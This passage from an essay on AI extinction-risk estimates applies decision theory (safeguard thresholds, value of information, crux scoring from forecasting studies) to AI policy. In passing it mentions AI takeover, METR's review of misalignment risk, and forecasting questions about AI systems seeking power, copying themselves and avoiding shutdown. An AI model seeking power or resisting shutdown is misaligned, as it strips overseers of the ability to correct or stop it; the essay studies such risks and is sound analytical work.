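Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (September 2026). Paul Christiano's warning is harder to interpret. Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026).

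Readers can't tell from these statements whether Hubinger or Christiano is more worried. If the risk is spread evenly over time, 10% over ten years is about 3% over three years, which few people would call high. If "high" means 15% over three years, that is about 42% over ten. Hubinger's "above 10%" also has no upper limit, and they describe different events, since an AI could take over without killing everyone. Christiano's warning would have been more useful with even a rough range, such as "between 10% and 40%".

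A number would have helped less with Anthropic's risk report, in which the company judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. METR reviewed that conclusion in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

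METR and Anthropic could have agreed on a figure, say 0.1%, and still disagreed about why the risk is low. If it is low because the models can't do much damage, the rating could be out of date when the next model arrives. There is more reason to hope the rating will last if training has made the models trustworthy. Hubinger also considers current models low-risk, which is consistent with his 10% estimate because most of the danger he sees could come from later models.

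### What officials do with a percentage

All these experiments assume that decision-makers see the numbers. The executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a former policy adviser at the British Treasury, thinks they often don't. By his account, if an official puts a percentage in advice to a minister, the minister's private office will probably send the advice back as too technical. If the number does get through, the minister probably won't know what to do with it. He has worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly. He also says that senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, and want help finding the right questions more than they want probabilities.

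He thinks numbers are useful when they show two people in the same room that their forecasts are 40 percentage points apart, a disagreement that words like "likely" or "could" would have hidden. He thinks decision-makers don't care whether one forecaster is 2% more accurate than another. He would count it as a success if the discussion exposed a risk that nobody had mentioned, even if the final advice contained no numbers.

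This is one man's experience, and he runs forecasting workshops, so he has an interest in the process being valuable. But it suggests that false precision is a smaller danger inside government than critics fear, because officials remove the numbers before a minister can misread them. Officials may also create the problem Kennedy had if they replace the adviser's "10%" with "a significant risk".

The host of *Doom Debates*, a show about AI risk, makes a similar case for asking guests their P(doom). He agrees that arguing over whether the right number is 30% or 70% would waste time. But more than a third of his guests give answers below 10% or above 90%, and he finds that their views on policy often follow from those answers. For example, the physicist Max Tegmark said above 90% in a debate with the policy analyst Dean Ball, who said below 0.1%. The host thinks this difference explained most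 of their disagreement about policy.

He estimates that a guest's answer provides about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. That is about right, because if a third of guests fall outside the range, learning whether a guest is inside it provides 0.92 bits. A figure with two decimal places, such as 2.76%, is one of about 10,000 possible values, which would be about 13 bits if they were all equally likely. Readers can use P(doom) to learn roughly where somebody stands without being misled, but they are badly misled if they treat it as a 13-bit measurement.

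Even that one bit can mislead a listener who draws the wrong conclusion from it. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people for their p(doom) as a quick way to find out where they stand, then asking them why. But its author, whose own figure is around 80%, assumes that an AI developer who answers below 1% probably doesn't know the arguments. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had a median of 0.38% after months of debate about those arguments. Treating a low number as a sign of ignorance discourages the listener from asking for the reasons.

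### What to say along with the number

*Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several things people mean by the term, including the probability that AI kills us within five to ten years, the probability that it does so within 80 to 200 years, and the probability that we die soon after someone builds artificial general intelligence. So anyone who publishes a figure should define the event and give a time span, or say what the figure is conditional on.

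The author should also describe the evidence, because a probability doesn't show how much knowledge is behind it. Friedman and colleagues distinguish probability from confidence, which is how sound a basis someone has for an estimate. Most people would say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. The president's advisers had much less to go on before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. According to KUNC's *In Facing National Security Dilemmas, CIA Puts Probabilities Into Words* (2014), the CIA's deputy director put the chance that bin Laden was in the compound at 60%, while other analysts put it at 40%. President Obama later called it "a 55-45 situation". Those odds are close to a coin toss, but unlike the odds for a fair coin, they could have changed with a new photograph.

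Friedman and Zeckhauser propose dividing confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how much reasonable people disagree, and how far new information could move the estimate. People who publish a P(doom) rarely mention the third. Suppose two researchers both say 10%. One expects to say between 9% and 11% next year, whatever happens. The other thinks a planned set of tests has a two-thirds chance of lowering her estimate to 1% and a one-third chance of raising it to 28%. A minister who can wait for the tests has much more reason to do so if she believes the second researcher.

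A forecaster could therefore make "my P(doom) is 10%" more useful by writing, "I think there is a 10% chance that AI kills nearly everyone by the end of 2036. This is a guess based on arguments and laboratory tests, and well-informed colleagues give estimates from 1% to 50%. If outside testers catch a leading model hiding dangerous abilities before the end of next year, I will raise my estimate to 20%. If they don't, I will lower it to 8%." These figures average to 10% only if she thinks the testers have a one-in-six chance of catching a model, so she has also made a prediction that readers can check within about a year.

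## When does a branch probability change a decision?

A minister reads that the risk is 10%, and may turn out to be 8% or 20% within a year. The difference matters to her in practice only if she would do something at 20% that she wouldn't do at 8%. Whether she would depends on what she could do about the risk, how well it would work and what it would cost.

### The threshold

Suppose an AI accident has probability p and would cause a loss L. A safeguard costs C and removes a share r of the risk. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is pL. With it, the government pays C and still faces an expected loss of (1 − r)pL. The safeguard is worth buying if

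C + (1 − r)pL < pL

which simplifies to

p > C / (rL)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, at which buying the safeguard and doing without it are equally good. If the safeguard costs $2 billion and halves the risk of a $100 billion accident, the threshold is 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. The safeguard is worth its cost at a risk of 10%, where it prevents $5 billion of expected damage, but not at 1%, where it prevents $0.5 billion.

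The minister doesn't need to know p exactly, as long as she knows which side of 4% it is on.

| Range of credible estimates | Net gain at the low end | Net gain at the high end | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% to 30% | $1 billion | $13 billion | Buy |
| 0.1% to 2% | −$1.95 billion | −$1 billion | Don't buy |
| 1% to 20% | −$1.5 billion | $8 billion | Depends on the estimate |

A better probability estimate can help her only in the third case, because in the other two, expert disagreement about the probability doesn't affect what she should do.

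She can apply the same test to a single branch. Suppose, just for the arithmetic, that Carlsmith's six-step chain described this accident. His total of 5.1% is above the 4% threshold. If the only question about his first premise is whether it deserves more than 65%, she can skip that argument, because even 100% would raise the total to only 8% and leave her decision the same. But the Disempowerment step could change her decision, because the total falls below 4% if that step drops from 40% to less than about 31%, and Carlsmith's reviewers gave it anything from 0.5% to 95%.

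According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, doctors have reasoned this way since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer published the idea. *The threshold model revisited* explains that they asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating a patient and not treating them. This threshold is high for dangerous surgery but low for a cheap, harmless drug, so a doctor may prescribe the drug on a suspicion.

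Regulators call the method break-even analysis. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018) notes that the US Department of Homeland Security had used it in much of its recent work on major counter-terrorism rules. In *The Limits of Quantification* (2014), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who used to run the White House office that reviews regulations, recommends it whenever officials can't quantify a rule's benefits. If they can't even give a range, he wants them to say what information is missing and under what conditions the rule would be justified. A minister could follow this advice by announcing that the safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 4%, and leaving critics to argue that the risk is lower.

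Farber (2014), in *Breaking Bad?*, doubts that officials who can't estimate a risk can reliably say how high or low it might be. He notes that agencies failed to anticipate terrorists flying planes into buildings, blowouts on deep-water oil rigs and a tsunami causing nuclear meltdowns. An agency that wrongly puts the top of its range at 2% will confidently reject the safeguard.

Farber also warns against asking only whether the risk is more likely than not to exceed the threshold. If there is an 80% chance that the risk is 1% and a 20% chance that it is 20%, the risk is probably below the 4% threshold. But the average risk is 4.8%, so the safeguard is worth buying.

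### What a better number is worth

Suppose the minister thinks the risk is either 1% or 20%, and considers these equally likely. Her overall probability is 10.5%, so buying the safeguard has an expected net gain of 0.105 × 50 − 2, or $3.25 billion. If she could learn which figure was right, she would buy the safeguard at 20%, for an expected net gain of $8 billion, and skip it at 1%, for a net gain of zero. These average $4 billion, so knowing the right figure is worth at most $0.75 billion to her.

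That is the value of information measured by how much it improves decisions. Forecasters sometimes measure it by how much it reduces uncertainty instead. By that measure, the answer would be just as valuable if the safeguard were free and she was going to use it regardless of the answer.

Real studies can be wrong, and their value falls faster than one might expect as the chance of error rises. The next table assumes that a study reports either 1% or 20% and has the same chance of being right in both cases.

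| Chance that the study is right | Her probability if it reports 1% | Her decision if it reports 1% | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.7% | Buy | Nothing |
| 80% | 4.8% | Buy | Nothing |
| 90% | 2.9% | Don't buy | $0.275 billion |
| 100% | 1% | Don't buy | $0.75 billion |

A study that is right 80% of the time would change her probability a lot, but she would buy the safeguard whatever it reported, so for this decision she shouldn't pay anything for it. The study is worth paying for only if it is right more than about 84% of the time. No method of estimating P(doom) has a track record that would support a claim of that accuracy.

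Now suppose there is no study, but she reads a mistaken estimate of 2%, trusts it completely and doesn't buy. By her earlier beliefs, she has given up $3.25 billion, more than four times what a perfect answer could have been worth. The loss is so much larger because she already had good reason to buy. If she had started out thinking the probability was 80% likely to be 1% and 20% likely to be 20%, the mistaken estimate would have cost her only $0.4 billion, while a perfect answer would have been worth $1.2 billion. So information is worth most when the decision is close, which is also when a misleading number does the least damage.

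### Can free information make a decision worse?

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence can't lower an ideal reasoner's expected utility, meaning the average value of the results she expects from her choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and recounts that Hosiasson, a Polish logician, had published a similar argument in 1931. Let A stand for the actions she could choose and E for the findings she might receive:

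Σ P(E) × max EU(A | E) ≥ max Σ P(E) × EU(A | E)

On the left, she picks the best action after seeing the finding, and on the right she picks a single action in advance. The left side can't be smaller, because she could respond to every finding with the action she would have picked in advance. The two sides are equal if that action is still best whatever she learns. If the minister gets a perfect answer, the left side is $4 billion and the right side is $3.25 billion. With the study that is right 80% of the time, both are $3.25 billion.

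The theorem concerns what she can expect in advance, so a particular finding may still mislead her by bad luck. It assumes that she revises her probabilities correctly and then chooses the best action. Ahmed and Salow stress in *Don't Look Now* that "free" information must take no time and forgo no opportunities, as well as cost no money. Learning the answer must also leave the outcomes unchanged. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the example of someone who would enjoy a crime novel less after finding out who the villain is.

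Ahmed and Salow think that free information can hurt even a careful reasoner if she can't tell exactly what she has learned. Imagine a clock hand that points to one of 60 unmarked positions, and she can judge its position only to within one place. She can bet that the position's number is odd or that it is even, and each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1 if she wins. Before looking, she would refuse both bets. If the hand is at 53, she learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Even now seems twice as likely as odd, so she bets on even and loses. The same thing happens wherever the hand points, so she would do better not to look. Some philosophers dispute this account of what she learns.

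Readers of P(doom) estimates are more likely to make ordinary mistakes. Ahmed and Salow cite work by Geanakoplos showing that the theorem also fails for people who take a signal at face value. If a published number can be expected to make its readers' decisions worse, they must be misreading it, spending too much time or money to get it, or facing a situation that the number has changed. In practice, the harm comes from trusting the number too much, anchoring on it, using it strategically, or the time or money spent getting it.

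The minister who believed the 2% over-trusted it. If she had known that forecasters are twice as likely to say "about 2%" when the risk is 1% as when it is 20%, she should have lowered her own probability only from 10.5% to 7.3%, and still bought the safeguard.

Anchoring can make one estimate look like several. Three independent forecasts of 2% would justify lowering her probability to 3.1%, which is below the threshold. But if the second and third forecasters started from the first one's number and barely adjusted it, she has little more evidence than one forecast provides and should stay near 7.3%. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that future forecasters might start from the published medians of the 2022 tournament, which would make their estimates converge without any new evidence.

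People also choose numbers for strategic reasons. A company that opposes the safeguard could commission ten forecasts and publish the lowest. If the minister knew this, she would learn little from that forecast, since the lowest of ten will probably be low whatever the risk is. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that among people who worry about AI, stating a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause.

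Even an accurate probability can take too long to get. Suppose the danger is spread evenly over ten years, so each year without the safeguard loses a tenth of its benefit. Waiting one year for a perfect answer has an expected gain of $3.5 billion, slightly more than the $3.25 billion from buying now. If the answer takes two years, the expected gain falls to $3 billion, so she should buy the safeguard now.

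### What an action would change

The benefit of the safeguard is r × p × L, so an error in r matters as much as an equally large error in p. In AI policy, r is often harder to estimate than p, and it can be negative because a well-meant policy may increase the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. He rejects the idea that developing it is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster.

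A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) applies this to whether Anthropic should stop on its own. The commenter supposes, for illustration, an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic continues and a 60% chance if it leaves the race to less careful rivals. Stopping would then double the risk of disaster from 20% to 40%, so the 20% risk is not by itself a reason to stop. Someone who thinks Anthropic's presence makes its rivals race harder could start from the same 20% and conclude that Anthropic should stop.

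The effect of each safeguard also matters more than the overall risk when a government chooses between them. One such safeguard is Anthropic's six-week delay, which affects only pretraining, the long first phase of training. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei said no specific security incident prompted the delay. According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

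The AI Futures Project put the delay into its model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the result in December 2026: the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Lifland expects more from a waiting period, a set time after building a new model during which a company may not use it to develop better ones. Anthropic has agreed to try 14 days. In Lifland's model, if Anthropic kept this up while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends as a law, the delays would be about two months and 3.5 to 5 months,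 respectively.

Based on this comparison, a minister who wants to buy time should prefer the waiting period to the training delay, whether her P(doom) is 1% or 50%. The exact numbers of days deserve less trust because they come from a group that recently had to revise its forecasts without a firm explanation of why its earlier model had failed. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, but they also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent support.

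Days of delay also don't measure safety directly. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 8%. At that rate, 2.5 days would reduce it by about 0.014 percentage points. But Anthropic says it is using the six weeks mainly to improve its security and its model's alignment. If that work removed even a hundredth of the 10% risk, it would reduce the risk by 0.1 points, about seven times as much as the delay alone. Someone who read only "2 to 3 days" could easily conclude that the decision was pointless.

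Much of the disagreement between Lifland and Amodei is about effects like these. Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and believes the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Agreeing on today's P(doom) might not bring them any closer on what to do.

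### When people disagree about the loss

The threshold also depends on L, which people often disagree about for moral reasons. Sunstein discusses a 2014 American rule that requires rear-view cameras in new cars. The Department of Transportation expected the rule to cost $546 million to $620 million, and could put a value on only $265 million to $396 million of benefits. It issued the rule anyway, partly because many of the victims are very young children, some run over by their own parents. A break-even analysis can show that such considerations would have to be worth about $200 million to justify the rule, but officials still have to decide whether they are.

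Disputes about AI can have the same source. Suppose two officials agree that the chance of the accident is 3%. One counts $100 billion of direct damage, so her threshold is 4%. The other adds $100 billion for deaths and lasting disruption, so his threshold is 2%. They give opposite advice about the safeguard, and more forecasting wouldn't resolve their disagreement. People can also disagree about C. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases will include in C the treatments that patients miss if AI is slowed down.

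### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

In 2014, American regulators valued preventing one death at about $9 million. Sunstein explains that such figures come from evidence that people will pay about $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Applied to all 8 billion people alive, the $9 million figure puts the loss from extinction at $72 quadrillion. A $2 billion safeguard that halved the risk of extinction would then be worth its cost if the risk without it were above about 1 in 18 million.

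Even a P(doom) of 0.01% is far above that, so a minister who trusted the estimate of r would not need to settle whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%. But nobody knows of a $2 billion programme that would halve the risk. If the programme removed only a millionth of the risk, the threshold would be 2.8%, which is between the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. The minister would then need to know both p and r, and would have a poor basis for estimating either.

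Some people also count everyone who might ever live. If that makes the loss a thousand times larger, the threshold for the safeguard that halves the risk falls to 1 in 18 billion. Even titotal's very doubtful figure of 3 in a billion for terrorists wiping out humanity would then justify spending $2 billion to halve that risk. If the loss is infinite, the threshold is zero, and any probability above zero justifies the spending. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance that God exists makes it rational to believe, because wrongly not believing would bring an infinite loss.

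A tiny probability can also count against the safeguard, which might slow down a careful company and let a reckless one build the dangerous system first. If extinction is valued at a thousand times $72 quadrillion, a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it is an expected loss of $72 billion, far more than the safeguard's $2 billion price. An official would have to judge whether the safeguard is slightly more likely to prevent extinction than to cause it. Nobody can estimate either probability to one part in a billion, so her decision would depend entirely on unsupported numbers.

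Dismissing all concern about AI as Pascal's wager would be unfair, because someone who puts the risk at 1% or 5% isn't relying on a tiny probability. Nuclear regulators worried about core melts that WASH-1400 put at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the 1% has no basis, not that it is too small to matter. The comparison with Pascal fits better when someone admits that the chance is minuscule but argues that the number of future people makes up for it.

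### Choices that nobody can undo

The threshold formula compares buying a safeguard now with never buying it, but sometimes the best choice is to wait. Suppose a company wants to publish the files that make up a powerful AI model, and nobody can recall them afterwards. If the model is harmless, publication is worth $3 billion to the public. If criminals can use it to do serious damage, publication causes a net loss of $20 billion. With a 10% chance of serious damage, publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × $3 billion − 0.1 × $20 billion, or $0.7 billion, which is better than never publishing.

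If six months of tests would establish whether the model is dangerous, and the delay would reduce the benefit of a harmless model to $2.5 billion, then waiting is worth 0.9 × 2.5, or $2.25 billion. A regulator would make an expensive mistake by permitting publication at once, even if her estimate of 10% were good. But if the tests would reveal nothing, waiting would only cost money. So she needs to know how informative the tests are likely to be before she decides to wait.

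Waiting helps only if people can still act when the results arrive. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society may need "the option to buy time". They said the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately slow the most advanced AI research, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

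An official can reasonably pay for such an option even if her current estimate is too low to justify using it. Suppose she puts the chance of the original $100 billion accident at 3%, because she thinks there is about a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 20% and that otherwise it is 1%. She shouldn't buy the $2 billion safeguard today, because 3% is below the 4% threshold. But if she expects to learn next year which figure is right, making sure she can still buy it then is worth up to about $0.8 billion, ignoring the risk of an accident before then. Similarly, someone with a low P(doom) could support building the tools for a slowdown while opposing a slowdown now.

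## Which branch probabilities are worth asking for?

An official who keeps an expensive safeguard available for another year has to decide what to find out in the meantime. A scenario tree can have dozens of branches, and an expert may need an hour to carefully estimate the probability of one. Researchers have tried to work out in advance which questions would be worth the effort.

### How much would an answer tell you?

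A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of the main outcome. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute that ran the 2022 tournament scored possible cruxes about AI. They scored each by its value of information, meaning how much the answer would reduce uncertainty rather than improve decisions.

To score a crux, a forecaster gives three probabilities: that the outcome will happen, that the crux will happen, and that the outcome will happen if the crux does. Her probability for the outcome if the crux doesn't happen follows from the partition formula. The score then uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a belief has moved. If she goes from an old probability p to a new probability q, the divergence is

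D(q‖p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

This is zero if she doesn't change her mind. Otherwise it is the improvement she would expect in her logarithmic score from reporting her new belief instead of her old one. She doesn't yet know which answer she will get, so the score averages over both, with U for the outcome and C for the crux:

Score = P(C) × D(P(U|C)‖P(U)) + P(not-C) × D(P(U|not-C)‖P(U))

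McCaslin and colleagues then divide by the entropy of the outcome, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which measures how uncertain she is beforehand. Entropy is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. It is also the highest score any crux could get, since no answer can remove more uncertainty than she has. Without this step, every question would seem useless to someone who puts extinction at one in a million, because she is nearly certain already.

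Suppose a forecaster puts an outcome at 5%. She thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening, and that the outcome's probability will be 15% if the crux happens and 2.5% if it doesn't. The table gives divergence and entropy in bits.

| | Probability of this answer | Probability of the outcome | Divergence from 5% | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 5% | | 0.286 |
| The crux happens | 20% | 15% | 0.101 | 0.610 |
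| The crux doesn't happen | 80% | 2.5% | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Average of the two answers | | 5% | 0.030 | 0.257 |

The average divergence is about a tenth of 0.286, so she can expect the crux to remove about 10% of her uncertainty. The fall in average entropy, from 0.286 to 0.257, gives the same figure, but the two measures agree only on average. She could easily end the year better informed but less sure, because if the crux happens, her probability rises from 5% to 15%, which is closer to an even chance, and her entropy more than doubles. A footnote in the study mistakenly equates divergence with a fall in entropy for a single answer.

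A crux can score high without being useful to anyone. Suppose a $2 billion safeguard would halve the risk of the $100 billion accident in the minister's example. She would buy it only if the risk were above 4%, so she would buy at 15% but not at 2.5%, and learning the answer before she decides is worth $0.6 billion to her. If the safeguard cost only $0.5 billion, the threshold would fall to 1% and she would buy at either probability. The answer would then be worth nothing for this decision, even though the crux would still remove 10% of her uncertainty.

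### Twenty-four interviews and 75 questions

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction, defined as a population below 5,000, by 2100. They then named events with at least a 10% chance of happening that would change that probability a lot. Most described a series of increasingly serious warning signs, for example one each by 2030, 2050 and 2070. The researchers turned these suggestions into 75 questions precise enough to settle later.

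Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these answers to help choose a short list, and the eight then spent about 20 minutes on each shortlisted question. For comparison, they also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting websites Metaculus and Manifold. The table gives some of their average answers.

| Event and deadline | Origin | Chance that it happens | Extinction risk if it happens, compared with now | Uncertainty removed |
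|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts find that the world's response hasn't reduced the danger (2050) | Interviews | 6% | 23 times | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections, the internet or housing (2030) | Interviews | 16% | 13 times | 3.55% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power (2050) | Interviews | 38% | 2.4 times | 1.59% |
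| AI passes for human in long written interviews (2030) | Website | 43% | 1.1 times | 0.27% |
| AI matches graduate students in a science exam (2040) | Website | 53% | About the same | 0.14% |

On average, the interview questions for 2030 were nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. More than 1,300 people on Metaculus had answered the exam question, which is about "human-machine intelligence parity". The superforecasters thought a yes was about as likely as not, and learning the answer would hardly have changed how likely they thought extinction was.

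The comparison is somewhat biased toward the interviews, because McCaslin and colleagues chose most of the short list for its high scores in the quick round and the website questions for their popularity. People also post questions on these sites out of interest in the subject, and few are trying to learn about extinction. Still, anyone who follows AI through the most popular forecasting questions is probably watching the wrong events.

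### One person's hundredfold increase

The score in the second row of the table depends almost entirely on one superforecaster. He gave AI systems a 0.5% chance of shutting people out in this way by 2030, but said that if it happened he would raise his probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For him the question removed 25% of the uncertainty. The other seven gave the event an average probability of 18%, but on average it would not have changed their estimates of extinction. Without him, the question's score would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%. The top question also ranks first because of a single person.

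McCaslin and colleagues defend using the average because one unusual person among eight may represent a real faction among forecasters. Eight people are too few to tell whether that is so. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no two questions on the superforecasters' short list differed significantly. The gap between interview and website questions is more robust. By the published averages, the 2030 interview questions would still be about six times as informative as the popular ones without that one answer.

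The superforecasters answered most of the questions twice, about two months apart, so comparing the two sets of answers shows how stable they were. A correlation of 1 would mean the second answers followed the same pattern as the first, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

| Correlation between the first and second answers | 2030 questions | 2050–2070 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the crux | 0.37 | 0.5 |
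| Probability of extinction if the crux happens | 0.2 | 0.92 |
| Score | 0.03 | 0.99 |

For the later dates, people were fairly consistent about how dangerous an event would be and less consistent about how likely it was. The 0.99 correlation seems to come largely from the person who scored the million-deaths question very highly both times, since the correlations for the lower-scoring questions were only 0.1 to 0.4. For 2030, a question's first score barely predicted its second. A question about AI revenue scored zero based on everyone's first answers and came second two months later. Part of the change is understandable, because one minute is very little time and the researchers had reworded some questions. But an official shouldn't choose between two 2030 questions based on these scores.

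Eleven experts also rated parts of the short list. On average, they put extinction at 17%, compared with the superforecasters' 0.25%. Their top question was whether the world would still lack a capable and demonstrably aligned AI in 2070, which removed 15% of their uncertainty but only 0.4% of the superforecasters'. The experts found questions for 2050 and 2070 about nine times as informative as those for 2030, so the answers they would learn most from will come decades too late for anyone who has to act soon.

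### Answers that don't add up

Conditional probabilities are hard to give, and the superforecasters' first answers often implied that extinction together with the crux was more likely than extinction overall. The survey software checked for this and prompted people to revise their answers.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* accepts such conflicts more readily. In its example, an expert first gives an outcome a 10% chance, then thinks through a related event and finds that her conditional probabilities imply 13%. The essay treats the change as a sign that the event is informative, and uses the inconsistent numbers in the formula.

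Noticing the conflict is useful, but scoring it this way is a mistake. Suppose the related event is a coin toss, and the expert now gives the outcome she is forecasting a 13% chance whether the coin lands heads or tails, only because she has thought about it for longer. The formula would still compare 13% with her original 10%, so the coin would appear to remove 1.4% of her uncertainty. That is a better score than the superforecasters gave to 19 of the 23 questions they rated. She should correct the 10% first and then score the crux.

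The essay's better point is that a researcher who imposes one tree on two people can hide some of their disagreement, because they may divide up the world differently. Someone who applies a single idea of government competence to every crisis will see questions about two crises as almost identical, while someone who judges each crisis separately needs both questions. The essay suggests that each person draw a tree and then put probabilities on the other's.

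The number of scenarios also grows quickly when forecasters are asked about several cruxes together. McCaslin and colleagues asked seven superforecasters about every combination of four cruxes, which required 32 probabilities from each forecaster across 16 scenarios. Ten cruxes would have produced 1,024 scenarios. The combinations were more informative than any single question. The group's estimate of extinction risk would rise to about 11 times its current level if all four events happened, and fall to about a third of it if none did.

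### Two groups who could not find a crux

People also look for cruxes to settle arguments. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, to work together to find out why they disagreed. In this adversarial collaboration, they looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds about existential catastrophe by 2100. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

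The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many of those who changed their estimates gave reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Poor debate had been one explanation for the same result in the 2022 tournament. This time people had moderated video calls and could summarise the other side's case well, but the groups' medians still differed by a factor of more than 100.

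One of the best cruxes they found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close 1.2 percentage points of the 22.7-point gap between the median pair of opponents, or about 5%. The sceptics gave such a finding a 1% chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. Although that is a tenfold increase, it would close less than one point of the gap. A coherent sceptic at 0.1% can't expect much more from other questions either, because she can give herself at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 1%.

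A single question can sometimes settle a large disagreement, although the institute suggests that it probably can't, because people with such a question would already disagree less. Suppose two people both think catastrophe has a 50% chance if superhuman AI arrives by 2030 and almost none if it doesn't. One gives early arrival a 2% chance and the other 80%, so their totals are 1% and 40%, and learning whether it arrives by 2030 would settle their dispute. The two groups' disagreement was different, because both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow and how soon. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

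Members of each group also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This is sensible if the peers are looking at new evidence, but if everyone in a group waits for the others, no one will change their mind.

### Measuring disagreement

The institute scores a crux for a pair of people by its value of discrimination, the amount by which the answer should reduce their disagreement. To measure their current disagreement, it adds up how much each person would expect to gain, in logarithmic score, by switching to the other's probability if the other were right. It repeats the sum with their probabilities given each possible answer to find the disagreement that would remain. It then averages over the answers using a single probability for the crux, which it gets from the geometric mean of the pair's odds.

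In an invented example, a sceptic gives a crux a 5% chance and a pessimist gives it 50%. Their odds are 1 to 19 and 1 to 1, so a compromise at the geometric mean of the odds is about 1 to 4.4, or 19%.

| | Sceptic's risk | Pessimist's risk | Gap | Disagreement, with today's set at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 1% | 20% | 19 points | 100 |
| The crux happens | 10.5% | 30% | 19.5 points | 41 |
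| The crux doesn't happen | 0.5% | 10% | 9.5 points | 48 |

The expected disagreement is 47, so resolving the crux would remove a little over half of it. A negative score would mean that the answer should drive the pessimist and the sceptic further apart. If the crux happens, the gap between their estimates grows slightly in percentage points but shrinks by more than half on the logarithmic measure, because the pessimist's estimate of the risk is then three times the sceptic's instead of 20 times. The useful fact for a minister with a 4% threshold is that both would then advise her to buy the safeguard, whereas today they give opposite advice.

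The example also shows why opponents can agree on a crux and look forward to the answer for opposite reasons, since each expects the other's probability to move. By her own figures, the sceptic expects her probability to stay at 1% on average and the pessimist's to fall to 11%. By his, the pessimist expects his to stay at 20% on average and hers to rise to 5.5%.

### Finding the number that matters in a tree

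Someone with a finished tree can look for its important numbers without recruiting forecasters. The AI Safety Camp map has a sensitivity tool that shows how fast the total (11.7% for the map's invented user) changes as each entry changes.

| What the user entered | Change in the total if the entry rises by 10 points |
|---|---|
| Risk if the danger comes from several AIs (10%) | 4.8 points |
| Risk if AI doesn't raise the danger (2%) | 2.0 points |
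| Chance that AI raises the danger (80%) | 1.2 points |
| Chance that a single AI with an internal model expects the catastrophe (30%) | 1.2 points |
| Risk from a single AI that expects the catastrophe (50%) | 0.9 points |

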